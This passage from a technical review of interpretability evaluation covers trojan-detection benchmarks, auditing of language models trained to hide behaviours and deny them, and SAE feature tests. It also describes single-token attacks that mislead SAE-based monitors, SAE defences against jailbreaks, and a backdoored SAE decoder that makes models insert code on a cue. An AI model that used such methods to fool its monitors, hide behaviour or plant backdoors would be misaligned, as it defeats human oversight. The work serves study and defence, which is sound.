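| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Internal units, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Target class, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Internal units, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Target class, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Directly optimised patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Feature-level patch (2021 method) | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Feature-level patch, fine-tuned generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
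| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

No single method led people to the right answer half the time on average. Showing them the pictures from all the methods together worked slightly better than the best single method, but sometimes did worse. For example, 97% of people recognised the smiley emoji from the CPPN pictures for the target class, compared with 70% of those who saw the pictures from all the methods.

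Results varied widely between trojans. With the 2021 method, 98% of people identified the fork, but only 1% did with its close relative that uses a fine-tuned generator. Both methods did almost perfectly on the sandwich. With only twelve trojans and this much variation, the five-point gap between the two methods' averages is weak evidence of which would do better on new trojans.

A score of 1% is also far below chance, so people weren't guessing at random. They picked whichever option looked most like the pictures, even when none was a close match. This can also produce false successes. TABOR has the highest score for style trojans, although its pictures look essentially like noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to resemble the right option more than the others. They conclude that no method worked in general for style trojans. Several of the methods produce a small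 patch, which may be a poor way to represent a change to the whole image.

The researchers also had CLIP take the survey, hoping to avoid the cost of human participants. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was at most 21% for any method.

### Internal units and saliency maps

Pictures of internal units helped less than pictures of the target class, scoring 24% compared with 37% when made with CPPN methods. Both Fourier methods scored at chance, so this finding depends on the CPPN results alone.

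The way the researchers chose the units may explain part of the gap. They ran ordinary validation images through the network, doubled the activation of each unit in the penultimate layer, and kept the ten units that most raised the target's logit on average. Doubling an activation $a_i$ adds $w_i a_i$ to the logit, where $w_i$ is the unit's weight towards the target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit responds only to the smiley emoji and has a weight of 2.0 and an average activation of 0.01 on ordinary images. It would score 0.02. A unit for green, slimy textures with a weight of 0.5 and an average activation of 0.4 would score 0.2. The procedure would therefore favour units that respond to real bullfrogs over a unit that responds to the trigger.

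Casper and colleagues separately tested 16 saliency methods on images that already contained a patch trigger. A saliency map marks the pixels that matter most for a prediction, so a good map should highlight the patch. They measured the correlation between each map and the patch's true position in 100 images, using the ResNet-50 and a second network, VGG-19. They compared the results with those of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average.

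The right answer is only partly known, because planting a trojan fixes which trigger goes with which class, but not which property of the trigger the network uses or which units detect it. The network might recognise the green star by its colour or by one of its points. If it used one point, a map that highlighted only that point would be accurate but would correlate poorly with the whole patch. The benchmark can therefore test a claim about the whole classifier, but not a claim that a particular unit detects smiley emojis.

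### Four secret triggers

The network contained four more natural-feature trojans that the 2023 paper kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find them and to beat the 49% achieved on the original twelve. Yun and colleagues set a new record with an entry that improved on the fine-tuned generator. Second place went to FEUD, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. FEUD uses CLIP to describe a synthesised trigger and a diffusion model to redraw it.

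For the secret trojans, entrants had to name the trigger without a list of options. The triggers were a spoon (which the network mistakes for a lawn mower), a carrot (drum), a chair (coho salmon) and a potted plant (punching bag). The trojans' success rates ranged from 17.6% to 40.0%. Two entries identified all four triggers, two identified three, and SNAFUE identified only the spoon.

Both entries that found all four compared the trojaned network with a clean one. TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson, uses CLIP's text embeddings to turn a concept's name into a direction in the network's activations. It then estimates how much moving in that direction raises a class's logit, using the same kind of gradient calculation that Carter and colleagues used for their atlas icons. Nicolson ranked concepts by how much larger this estimate was in the trojaned network than in a clean pretrained one. Subtracting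 the clean network's value removes most of what any ImageNet classifier associates with the class and leaves mainly what the poisoning added. An engineer looking for natural errors usually has no clean network to compare against.

Another problem is that a guess counted as wrong may still be a correct interpretation of the network. SNAFUE suggested boxing gloves for the punching bag and a barrel for the drum, and neither was the planted trigger. But boxing gloves probably do make a classifier more likely to predict "punching bag", because the two often appear together in photographs.

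In the 2023 study, only two of the four patch triggers made it into SNAFUE's final ten images, even though Casper and colleagues had added all four to the images it searches. One possible reason is that SNAFUE filters out images that the network treats as too similar to the target class. A trigger that works on its own would be among the first images removed.

Style trojans remained difficult. Moore and Shriver, who developed FEUD, published its captions for each trojan. It captioned the clownfish trigger "there is a picture of a clown fish in the water", but for the jaguar style it described a dog standing in the grass with a toy. That trojan's target class is the vizsla, a breed of dog, so FEUD seems to have recovered the target instead of the trigger.

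### Are planted associations easier to find?

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning tends to create a strong association, which may make trojans much easier to find than real bugs. In the poisoned language-model classifiers of *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), planted triggers worked at least 98.7% of the time, far more often than Goh and colleagues' dollar signs, which were not planted.

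However, stronger associations were not always easier to find within the benchmark. The elephant-skin style fooled the network every time, but only 4% of people identified it after seeing all the pictures. The natural-feature trojans were the weakest, and people recognised them most often. The survey may partly explain this, since it offered words as options for natural features and pictures for the other two types. Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, who submitted another entry, found that when they synthesised images to maximise the target's logit, the features that the class had acquired in ordinary training tended to drown out the trojan.

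The benchmark is also easier than real debugging because every method was given the target class and the researchers knew there was a trigger to find. Someone examining an ordinary ImageNet classifier would have a thousand possible target classes and no guarantee that any of them had an interesting weakness.

The competition report calls the test a "basic sanity check", which seems about right. Finding the fork doesn't show that a method would find a subtler association that nobody planted. A method that misses it is less promising, but Casper and colleagues hesitate to treat even failure as strong evidence, because there were few trojans and the survey had quirks.

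### Planted behaviour in language models

Researchers have since extended the design to other kinds of model, including the time-series forecasters in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), but most of the newer work concerns language models. In a 2023 competition, entrants were given the outputs that a model's trojans produce and had to recover the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best entries achieved a recall of about 0.16, roughly what one gets by sampling random sentences similar to the example triggers. As with the boxing gloves, the known answers were not the only correct ones, because entrants also found many unintended triggers that produced the right output.

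In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted whole patterns of behaviour instead of single triggers. They trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to the user or opposing AI regulation, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. The most effective tools had another model write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Tools that read a model's internals helped mainly when the model was easier to audit. Some tools produced accurate evidence when tested alone but didn't improve the agent's conclusions. Because the researchers knew which behaviour they had planted, they could tell that these tools had worked and that the agent had failed to make use of them.

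Researchers who plant a behaviour may still not know how the model represents it. In an experiment described in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), researchers trained SAEs on a question-answering model whose trojan was triggered by the word "playfully", then looked for a feature that represented the trojan. They compared the features active in texts with the trigger, with the harmless word "talkative", and with neither. The differences they found also appeared between harmless texts, so they couldn't conclude that the SAEs had learned such a feature. The model may not have represented the trojan as a single feature, or the SAEs may have missed it.

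In another experiment, simple linear classifiers could tell from a model's activations whether a trojan was active. Their performance depended mostly on how the trojan had been planted. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.998 when the target phrase came immediately after the trigger in the poisoned training texts, and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later. In the first case, the model is about to write the target phrase when its activations are measured, so the classifiers may have detected the upcoming output rather than the trigger.

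The training method also affects what interpretability tools recover, and crude planting can make a behaviour harder to find as well as easier. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the *Pando* models to follow the same hidden rules, but used pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of only target answers. This repaired much of the damage that the original training had done to the models' general abilities. The logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words, also tended to improve most at revealing the rule in the models whose abilities recovered most. In a second collection of 19 models, success with the logit lens correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test.

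Planting a behaviour can also leave traces that give it away. Minder and colleagues had earlier shown that after narrow training, the difference between the new and the original model's activations can reveal the subject of the training. Wang and colleagues found such traces in models with a planted quirk about baking cakes, but almost none in a new set of models with planted medical biases, such as choosing low doses for Asian patients. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* similarly isolates planted behaviours by keeping only the main direction in which training changed the weights. Like the two winning entries on the secret trojans, these techniques need the original model.

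Among the medical models, how general ability related to detectability depended on the bias. For the racial bias, models with higher medical accuracy revealed more bias-related words in their activations (a correlation of 0.49). For a bias towards diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, models better at ordinary conversation revealed fewer such words (−0.40). These are only correlations, but they suggest that a tool's score on planted behaviours can change with how the model was trained, even if the behaviour stays the same.

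## Prompts chosen with sparse-autoencoder features

Even without a planted trigger, researchers can test the description of a language model's feature by using it to choose words and seeing how the model reacts, as Mu and Andreas did with their sentence pairs. SAEs make this possible for thousands of features at once, with another language model writing the descriptions.

Suppose a classifier sorts news articles by topic and sometimes files business stories under sport. To find out why, we could:

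1. run two sets of business stories through the model, those it gets right and those it calls sport, and record the SAE activations;
2. pick out features that are more active in the second set and that raise the score for sport;
3. read their descriptions, one of which might be "league tables";
4. add a ranking of companies, laid out like a league table, to a story the model had classified correctly;
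5. record the feature's activation, the activations of other features, and the class scores.

As in the igloo example, the other activations matter because if dozens of features have changed, we don't yet know which of them raised the sport score.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool for doing some of this by hand. For each feature, it shows the texts that activate it most and the model's average probability for each class at different levels of activation. Users can also enter new text to see whether the feature activates. In the published example, a high probability of "Sports" accompanies a feature for sports statistics at every activation level. This is only a correlation, because articles with sports statistics usually contain other signs that they are about sport. Entering a league table of companies would be more informative.

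### Why text is harder than images

An optimiser can't adjust text in small steps as it can pixel values, because language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model turns each token into an embedding, and we can use the gradient to compute how that embedding would have to change to raise a feature's activation. However, the changed embedding usually doesn't match any token. Search methods therefore either adjust the embedding and then switch to the nearest token, or use the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens and test them.

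Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, compared several such methods. One of them, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), looks for a text $t$ of $n$ tokens that maximises

$$f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i,$$

where $f(t)$ is the feature's activation, $p_i$ is the probability that a language model gives to token $i$ after the preceding ones, and $\lambda$ controls how much fluency counts. A similar search without the second term mostly produced text far less predictable than human writing. Even with it, EPO can get stuck, because it changes one token at a time and a better sentence may need two changes that each make things worse alone. Graham and colleagues got better results by having a language model rewrite the candidates every so often.

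A word's effect also depends on the words around it. In another task, the model completed a short story about economists who had studied a politician's healthcare plan. One sentence of the story could be changed, and the aim was to make the model call the plan "rash" instead of "sound". EPO found a garbled sentence containing "shingles" and "fever", which worked by making "rash" more likely in its medical sense rather than as a judgment of the plan. Small edits can also affect features that have no obvious connection with the edited word. When "estate" replaced "bounce" in a headline about Google shares, one SAE feature went from rank 9,715 to rank 9, according to *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

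Finally, a concept may be spread over many features. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* discusses a known problem called *feature absorption*, in which a feature for mathematics stays inactive on a text about algebra because a more specific algebra feature is active instead. SAE training encourages this because the sparsity penalty is smaller for one active feature than for two. Adding a sentence about algebra would then fail to activate the mathematics feature, even though the feature's description seems right. Someone trying to remove mathematics from a text may silence one feature but leave several others active.

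### Does new text activate the feature?

Many researchers check only the first link in this chain, by having a language model write new text from a description and recording the feature's activation on it. For the input score in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences meant to activate the feature and five neutral ones, and the description passed if the first group had a higher average activation. Descriptions made in the usual way, from the texts that activate a feature most, passed for about 57% of SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 86% of such descriptions passed.

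The difference between these figures may have little to do with the quality of the descriptions. A neuron has some activation on almost any text, so even a useless description would pass about half the time. An SAE feature is often at zero on all ten sentences, and a tie counts as a failure.

Puri and colleagues instead compare the new texts with ordinary ones, because asking a language model to avoid a topic can bias what it writes. Let $q$ be the probability that a text written from the description activates the feature more than an ordinary text does. Their clarity score is $|2q - 1|$, which is 0.8 if $q$ is 0.9 and zero if $q$ is 0.5. The score is also high if the new texts reliably activate the feature *less* than ordinary ones. This suits neurons that represent a concept by low values, but an attacker would have to know whether the texts raise or lower the activation.

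The test sentences may also be too easy. *SAEExplainer* (2026) requires varied sentences of 15 to 30 words that match the description unambiguously. A feature could respond to all of these and still fail to respond to the less typical cases that an attack would probably need, such as a league table in a story about banks.

In a much harder task, Graham and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write a strongly activating text for each of 205 SAE features from Gemma and Llama models. They gave it each feature's published description and the texts from a large corpus that activated the feature most. GPT-4o's text activated the feature more strongly than the best corpus text for only 17% of the features. EPO, which doesn't use the descriptions, beat GPT-4o for 97%.

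Most of the descriptions may still be correct. The best corpus text was selected from a huge number of texts, and even a correct description may not help anyone write one that activates the feature more strongly. But one description clearly misled GPT-4o, because the feature responded mostly to the number "1". EPO can also suggest better descriptions. The corpus texts for another feature pointed to recent celebrities, but EPO got higher activations with famous people from the past. We could test the broader description with ordinary sentences about other historical figures.

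### Bad descriptions and unreliable features

When new text fails to activate a feature, the description may be wrong, or the feature may not respond reliably to the concept its examples share. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* separates these possibilities with a test that uses examples instead of a description. The researchers tested an SAE with about a million features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored high for interpretability, 82 (6%) responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth.

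The failures don't seem to come from flaws in the new texts. Raters who didn't know each text's source judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% of real examples.

The 6% may be too low for SAE features in general. The study excluded features that were too rare or that stopped responding when their own examples were shortened, which left only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled. SAEs with more features also had lower average sensitivity. With a larger SAE, an attacker might therefore find more specific words to use, but the features might be less likely to respond to them.

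Researchers call a feature "dead" if it never activates on any text in the usual collections. The output-centric study took 1,850 dead features from Gemma 2 2B and identified the tokens that each feature's vector makes more or less likely in the output. For each feature, Gemini wrote 150 sentences from descriptions based on these tokens, and the researchers assembled another 1,450 short sequences from the tokens themselves. Of the features from the residual stream, 62% activated on at least one of these texts, compared with 9.1% of those from the MLP layers (the blocks of neurons).

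The descriptions contributed little to this success. Sentences written by Gemini activated 12% of the revived features, while a single token after the start-of-text marker activated 73%. A lone token at the start of a text is an unusual input, so these activations may be weak evidence of what the features do in normal prose. It would also be useful to know how many of the features random tokens would have revived.

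### Rewriting a text to remove one feature

The output-centric study describes a feature that an attack could exploit. The feature activates mainly on sentences about business competition and makes the model more likely to write about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A story about two companies competing for a third should make "war" more likely, even if nobody in it is hostile. Testing this would require measuring both the feature's activation and the model's output. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) measured both for features that distinguish human from AI writing.

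They trained SAEs on four layers of Gemma-2-2b, had Gemini describe the features, and built a detector that adds up the features' contributions. If $h_i$ is the highest activation of feature $i$ on any token in the text, and $\beta_i$ is its weight towards "AI", then rewriting the text changes the detector's logit by

$$\Delta\,\text{logit} = \sum_i \beta_i\,\Delta h_i.$$

This has the same form as the margin between "corridor" and "clean room" in the igloo example, so each feature's share can be calculated exactly. Using the highest activation makes editing harder, because the editor has to find every occurrence of a word that activates the feature. For example, if a feature responds to the word "potential" and the word occurs three times with activations of 5, 4 and 4, deleting the first occurrence lowers $h_i$ only to 4.

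Dugan and colleagues sampled up to 50 active features from each of 1,000 texts per dataset, half written by people and half by AI. They gave Gemini one feature's description at a time and asked it to remove only that feature from the text. They then compared the resulting change in the logit with the change from setting the feature to zero and leaving the text unchanged. The table shows the results for features whose descriptions had scored above 0.7 in an earlier test. A shift of 1 equals the feature's average activation.

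| Texts | Detector | Shift in target feature | Shift in other features | Effects with the same sign | Rank correlation of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed topics | original model and SAEs | 0.38 | 0.12 | 59.9% | 0.41 |
| Mixed topics | retrained SAEs | 0.37 | 0.14 | 80.8% | 0.54 |
| Mixed topics | retrained model and SAEs | 0.63 | 0.27 | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| Peer reviews | original model and SAEs | 0.63 | 0.07 | 89.2% | 0.81 |
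| Peer reviews | retrained SAEs | 0.55 | 0.12 | 92.4% | 0.80 |
| Peer reviews | retrained model and SAEs | 0.74 | 0.14 | 99.1% | 0.80 |

The rewrites changed the target feature more than the others in every case, and features with larger effects when set to zero also tended to have larger effects when Gemini removed them from the text. This is good evidence that many of the descriptions are accurate enough to guide an edit. The results are much better for peer reviews than for mixed topics, probably because many of the peer-review features respond to single words that are easy to avoid. On mixed topics, the original SAEs' most common features respond to punctuation and the ends of sentences, which an editor can rarely remove. Rewriting shifted one punctuation feature by only 0.01.

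Recording changes in other features helps show how much of a rewrite's effect comes from the target feature. In the peer reviews, one feature responds to the word "paper" and counts towards "human". Setting it to zero changed the logit by −0.219 on average, where a negative change means that the text looked more like AI. Rewriting the text changed the logit by −0.229 and hardly shifted other features. For a feature that responds to "is", setting it to zero changed the logit by −0.298, while rewriting changed it by −0.911. The rewrites almost eliminated this feature too, but that can account for only about a third of their effect. The rest came from other features that changed along with it.

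Some of this extra effect may come from the editor. Gemini is an AI, so its rewrites may make any text look more like AI writing, whichever feature it is told to remove. A constant shift wouldn't affect the rank correlations, but it would distort the measured effects of individual features. Dugan and colleagues could have measured this shift by giving Gemini the description of a feature absent from the text.

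The quality of the descriptions seems to matter. In the detector with a retrained model, the correlation was 0.78 for the quarter of features with the lowest description scores and 0.87 for the quarter with the highest. But there were only 124 features, and the best descriptions may belong to features that respond to one word.

Removing a feature is also an easier test of its description than adding it. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears without "Hello" in the data, the description will probably mention only "Tom". Deleting every "Tom" will then silence the feature and make the description look correct, but adding "Tom" to a new sentence without "Hello" will not activate it. In an informal check, about half of the descriptions were essentially perfect, and the rest were too broad in this way to varying degrees.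 The igloo and the dollar signs were additions, so results from removals may overestimate how well similar attacks would work in text.

### Changing the answer

Dugan and colleagues also tested whether the features together explain the detector's decisions. They had Gemini rewrite 2,500 AI texts from each dataset, either with general instructions or with a list of the features that had contributed most. The simplest general instruction changed the detector's answer for at most 8.7% of the texts. Three rounds of rewriting with the feature list changed it for at least 60% in five of the six settings. The sixth setting reached only 22%, which Dugan and colleagues attribute to the evidence being spread over about 150 features, too many for a short list to cover.

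This is a large advantage over the baseline, but the descriptions may not explain all of it. Gemini was also given each feature's location in the text and how much it contributed, along with an updated list after each round. This information might have helped even if the descriptions had been useless. Repeating the experiment with the descriptions shuffled among the features would show how much they add.

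Other attacks use SAE features without anyone reading a description of them. Shu, Kosuga and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Wise Perturbations via Sparse Autoencoders for Adversarial Text Generation*, studied model safeguards using only activations and vectors, so their results can't confirm or refute an interpretation of a feature. Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, also used activations to select features, in Gemma-2-2B, and in their main experiment they amplified those features inside the model instead of rewording the prompt.

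### Prompts designed from a circuit

An interpretation can also describe a *circuit*, a group of components that work together. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". According to the study, some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others pass this information on, and a third group then copies "Mary" rather than "John".

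If the model relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" too should cause it to make errors. The researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day." before the one about the milk. As a control, they used the same templates but repeated "John" instead.

| Text | Average lead of the right name, in logits | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| "John" repeated once more | 3.64 | 0.4% |
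| "Mary" repeated | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The attack follows directly from the interpretation, and the control shows that adding just any sentence would not have had the same effect. Neither was true of Mu and Andreas's edited sentences. The result supports the claim that the model uses repetition to choose between the names.

This result is weaker evidence about the heads. The researchers admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort. They also found that the heads that normally attend to the second "John" attended to the second "Mary" as well, which their analysis didn't cover. Testing the heads by switching them off would be difficult because GPT-2 has backup heads. When the researchers disabled all the heads they had first identified as copying the name, others took over, and the right name's lead fell by only 5%.

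García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how GPT-2 small completes three-letter acronyms. For example, "The Chief Executive Officer (CE" should continue with "O". They swapped activations between prompts and found three attention heads that mattered most for the last letter. They chose the misleading words without using these heads, through a gradient search that changed the third word until the model got the letter wrong, and collected 1,000 such cases.

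Words beginning with A were six times more likely to appear in these cases than in the original data, and words beginning with S three times more likely. García-Carrasco and colleagues then multiplied each head's output by the model's output weights for the letters to get the head's direct contribution to each logit. Head 10.10, one of the three, contributed most to the errors, and it pushed the model towards Q for words with A or S.

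This explanation covers errors already found, and the way they were found makes it harder to judge. All the cases were failures, so some components were bound to favour a wrong letter. Head 10.10 might push towards Q even in acronyms with A that the model completes correctly. The search may have reached some words more easily than others, which would affect how often each letter appears. Since only one word changed and the list contained only single-token nouns, García-Carrasco and colleagues could have tried every noun on the list with a sample of word pairs and counted the errors for each letter.

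Someone could test their explanation on new acronyms. If head 10.10 causes the errors, replacing its output with its average over other acronyms should correct many of the errors involving A and S but help much less with other letters.

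## Inputs that activate a feature without its concept

Researchers usually take a feature's activation as a sign that its concept is present in the input. An attacker can try to activate the feature when the concept is absent, or suppress it when the concept is present. If the attack succeeds, the feature's description may be wrong, or it may be accurate on ordinary data and fail only on inputs chosen to make it fail.

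### Changing one word

The main study of such attacks on SAEs is *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, which first circulated in 2025 as *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*. It considers a user who wants to mislead someone monitoring a language model through SAE features. This attacker has access to the model and the SAE but can only replace one input token or add one at the end.

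The researchers tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models on texts of 5 to 30 tokens. After each text they added "The previous sentence is about" and recorded the SAE features at the last token. To compare two texts, they took the $k$ most active features for each and calculated the overlap,

$$\frac{|I_k(z) \cap I_k(z')|}{k},$$

where $I_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ most active features. Even unrelated texts had some features in common, perhaps partly because they all ended with the same words. The main experiments used pairs with an initial overlap below 30% (35% for the smallest model).

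One changed token could nearly double the overlap with an unrelated text, or reduce the overlap with the original text to between 20% and 30%. The table shows three of the published examples, all successful attacks on news headlines.

| Headline | Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated sales decline in August | "sales" becomes "defenses" | overlap with a headline about an athlete | 27.1% | 61.3% |
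| Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views | "Depot" becomes "UITableView" | overlap with the original | 100% | 23.8% |
| Colgate to cut workforce | "to" becomes "mycelium" | rank of one feature by activation | 4 | 1,247 |

The researchers also tried to switch individual features on or off. They succeeded for over 60% of the features they selected, and for about 90% when switching features off. These are averages over every position in the text, so an attacker who picked the best position would do better. The attack consistently failed only when they tried to switch on the features that were least active on the original text. They suspect that many of these are dead features.

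It is harder to establish whether the concepts were still present. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the model's activations to detect four broad properties, such as whether a headline was about business. After the attacks, the classifiers' miss rates rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. This suggests that the broad subject survived, but most SAE features are much narrower than "business". A single token is also a large part of a short headline, and "UITableView" is a programming term, so a feature for code should activate on it.

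For comparison, replacing a word with a synonym left an average overlap of 66% to 73% with the original text's features, so many features changed even without an attack. But it never switched any of the selected individual features on or off. A monitor who had tested those features only on reworded sentences would have thought them reliable.

The closest thing to a test of a feature's description uses features from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. One of them activates on words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In a sentence about a man who was stabbed several times but grabbed a radio and hurled it against a post, replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" stopped the feature from activating on "hurled", although the sentence still described the throw. The researchers published only a few examples of this kind, so we don't know how often such replacements work.

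### SAEs inside the running model

In those experiments the SAE only read the model's activations. Researchers can also insert it into the model, so that later layers receive the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{h} = Dz$ instead of the original activations $h$. The effect on security then depends on what the reconstruction leaves out or adds.

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether inserting a sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a model defends it against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. Their attackers had full access to the model, including the SAE. Across six models, inserting an SAE lowered the median success rate from 55.0% to 19.05% for one attack and from 19.35% to 9.7% for another. For these results, the paper's text describes attacks optimised against the defended model, but a figure caption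 describes attacks transferred from the undefended one, which would be an easier test for the defence.

This result is compatible with the study of single-word changes, because Saiyed and colleagues measured what the model wrote and did not check whether any feature's description was correct. A feature's activation can be easy to manipulate even if the reconstruction removes something that a jailbreak depends on.

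The defense worked much better when fewer features were active. On Gemma 2 9B, attacks made against the ordinary model succeeded against the defended one 0.9% of the time with about 11 active features and 21.2% with about 310. A sparser reconstruction discards more of the original activations, including, it seems, much of what the attacks rely on. It also discards information the model needs for ordinary tasks, and Saiyed and colleagues found a trade-off between robustness and normal performance that depended on the layer.

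A malicious SAE can also change a model's behavior while its feature readings stay the same. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who publishes an altered SAE but can't change the language model, the user's prompts or the software that runs them. The attacker alters only the decoder, which turns features back into activations. For any given $h$, the encoder still produces the same feature activations $z$, but the decoder turns them into a different vector, which is passed to the model.

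Ahlers and colleagues used a harmless payload, a line of code that prints "Hello World". With the altered SAE inserted, models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families often added this line to programs without being asked. Another version caused the insertion only when the prompt contained a particular cue, such as a year. An altered SAE could have strong effects even when several standard measures of SAE quality changed fairly little.

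Here, a description of the feature's effect would become false, but a description of what activates the feature would remain correct, so testing the description of what activates it can't reveal the problem. Comparing the model's outputs with and without the SAE might reveal it if the test prompts include the cue. The attack has no effect if researchers only read the features and don't pass the SAE's reconstruction to later layers.

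### How one feature activates another's detector

Superposition offers an explanation for false activations that doesn't require a bad description. Suppose a network stores two features along the directions $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The input contains only the second feature, at strength 5, so the activations are

$$h = 5 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (3,\ 4).$$

A detector for the first feature multiplies $h$ by $v_1$ and gets 3.0. If its threshold is 2, it reports that the first feature is present, although the feature's true strength is zero.

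The practical effect depends on the data. If the second feature never exceeds a strength of 3 on ordinary inputs, it adds at most 1.8 to the first detector's reading, and the reading stays below the threshold. The description of the first feature could then pass every test on ordinary data. An attacker would need an input with an unusually strong second feature, or one that combines several features in a way that ordinary inputs never do.

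Overlap can also hide a feature that is present. If the first feature has strength 3 and a third feature, with direction $(-0.6, 0.8)$, has strength 4, the activations are $(0.6, 3.2)$. The first detector then outputs 0.6 and does not fire.

With any number of features, the reading for feature $j$ is

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and all the directions have length one. The sum is called *interference*. In a large network, an attacker doesn't need a single strong overlap. Thirty features with a strength of 1 and an overlap of 0.1 would also add 3.0. An SAE's encoder can learn to cancel some of this, but it can't cancel all of it when there are more features than dimensions.

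Elhage and colleagues tested the idea in their toy models, which compress a list of features into fewer hidden units and then reconstruct it. Without superposition, the first output depends only on the first input, with weights $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$. With superposition, the weights are closer to $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \dots)$, so an attacker can change the first output through inputs that should not affect it. Vulnerability to small perturbations more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. The researchers were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in real networks.

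### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

If interference causes an error, the overlaps between features should predict which changes to the input will cause it. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task in which each input number is evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The true class can be recalculated after an attack to check whether the network's answer is wrong. The network has to pass the evidence for $k$ classes through a layer with fewer than $k$ units.

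For a small change $\delta$ to the input, the best way to raise the target class over the source class is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_{\text{target}} - w_{\text{source}}),$$

where $W_e$ maps the input to the hidden layer and $w_c$ is the direction along which the network reads class $c$. An attack therefore also changes the evidence for a third class if that class's direction overlaps with the difference between the other two. Attacks found by optimisation had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with this formula for six classes in two dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

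The formula and the optimiser should agree with or without superposition, because the network is linear, the formula is the gradient of the margin between the two classes, and the optimiser follows gradients. Their close match is therefore weak evidence about the role of superposition. A better test is to give the hidden layer enough units for each class to have its own direction. With that change, the researchers found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts. An input could still change the prediction, but only by changing the correct answer too.

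Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer before the class scores. When they attacked a picture of a truck to make the network classify it as a car, the score for "ship" rose and the score for "horse" fell. They predicted such side effects from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, predictions and measurements correlated at 0.89 when the layer had two units and at 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The 0.89 is probably partly due to two numbers determining all ten scores, so that changing one score almost inevitably changes the others. On CIFAR-100, the correlation fell less steeply, from 0.61 with 20 units to 0.34 with 100.

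Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, looked for the reverse effect. They trained toy models on attacked examples, which made the models more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. In the published comparison, the ordinary model had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. But robust models were often less vulnerable than their superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

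Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real network, so for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of SAEs as a proxy. With the same number of active features, SAEs reconstructed the activations of robust versions of the network more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other explanation. But the robust networks' activations may vary along fewer directions, which would also make them easier to reconstruct. In Stevinson and colleagues' experiments, using fewer directions went with more interference, so lower reconstruction error might even indicate more superposition.

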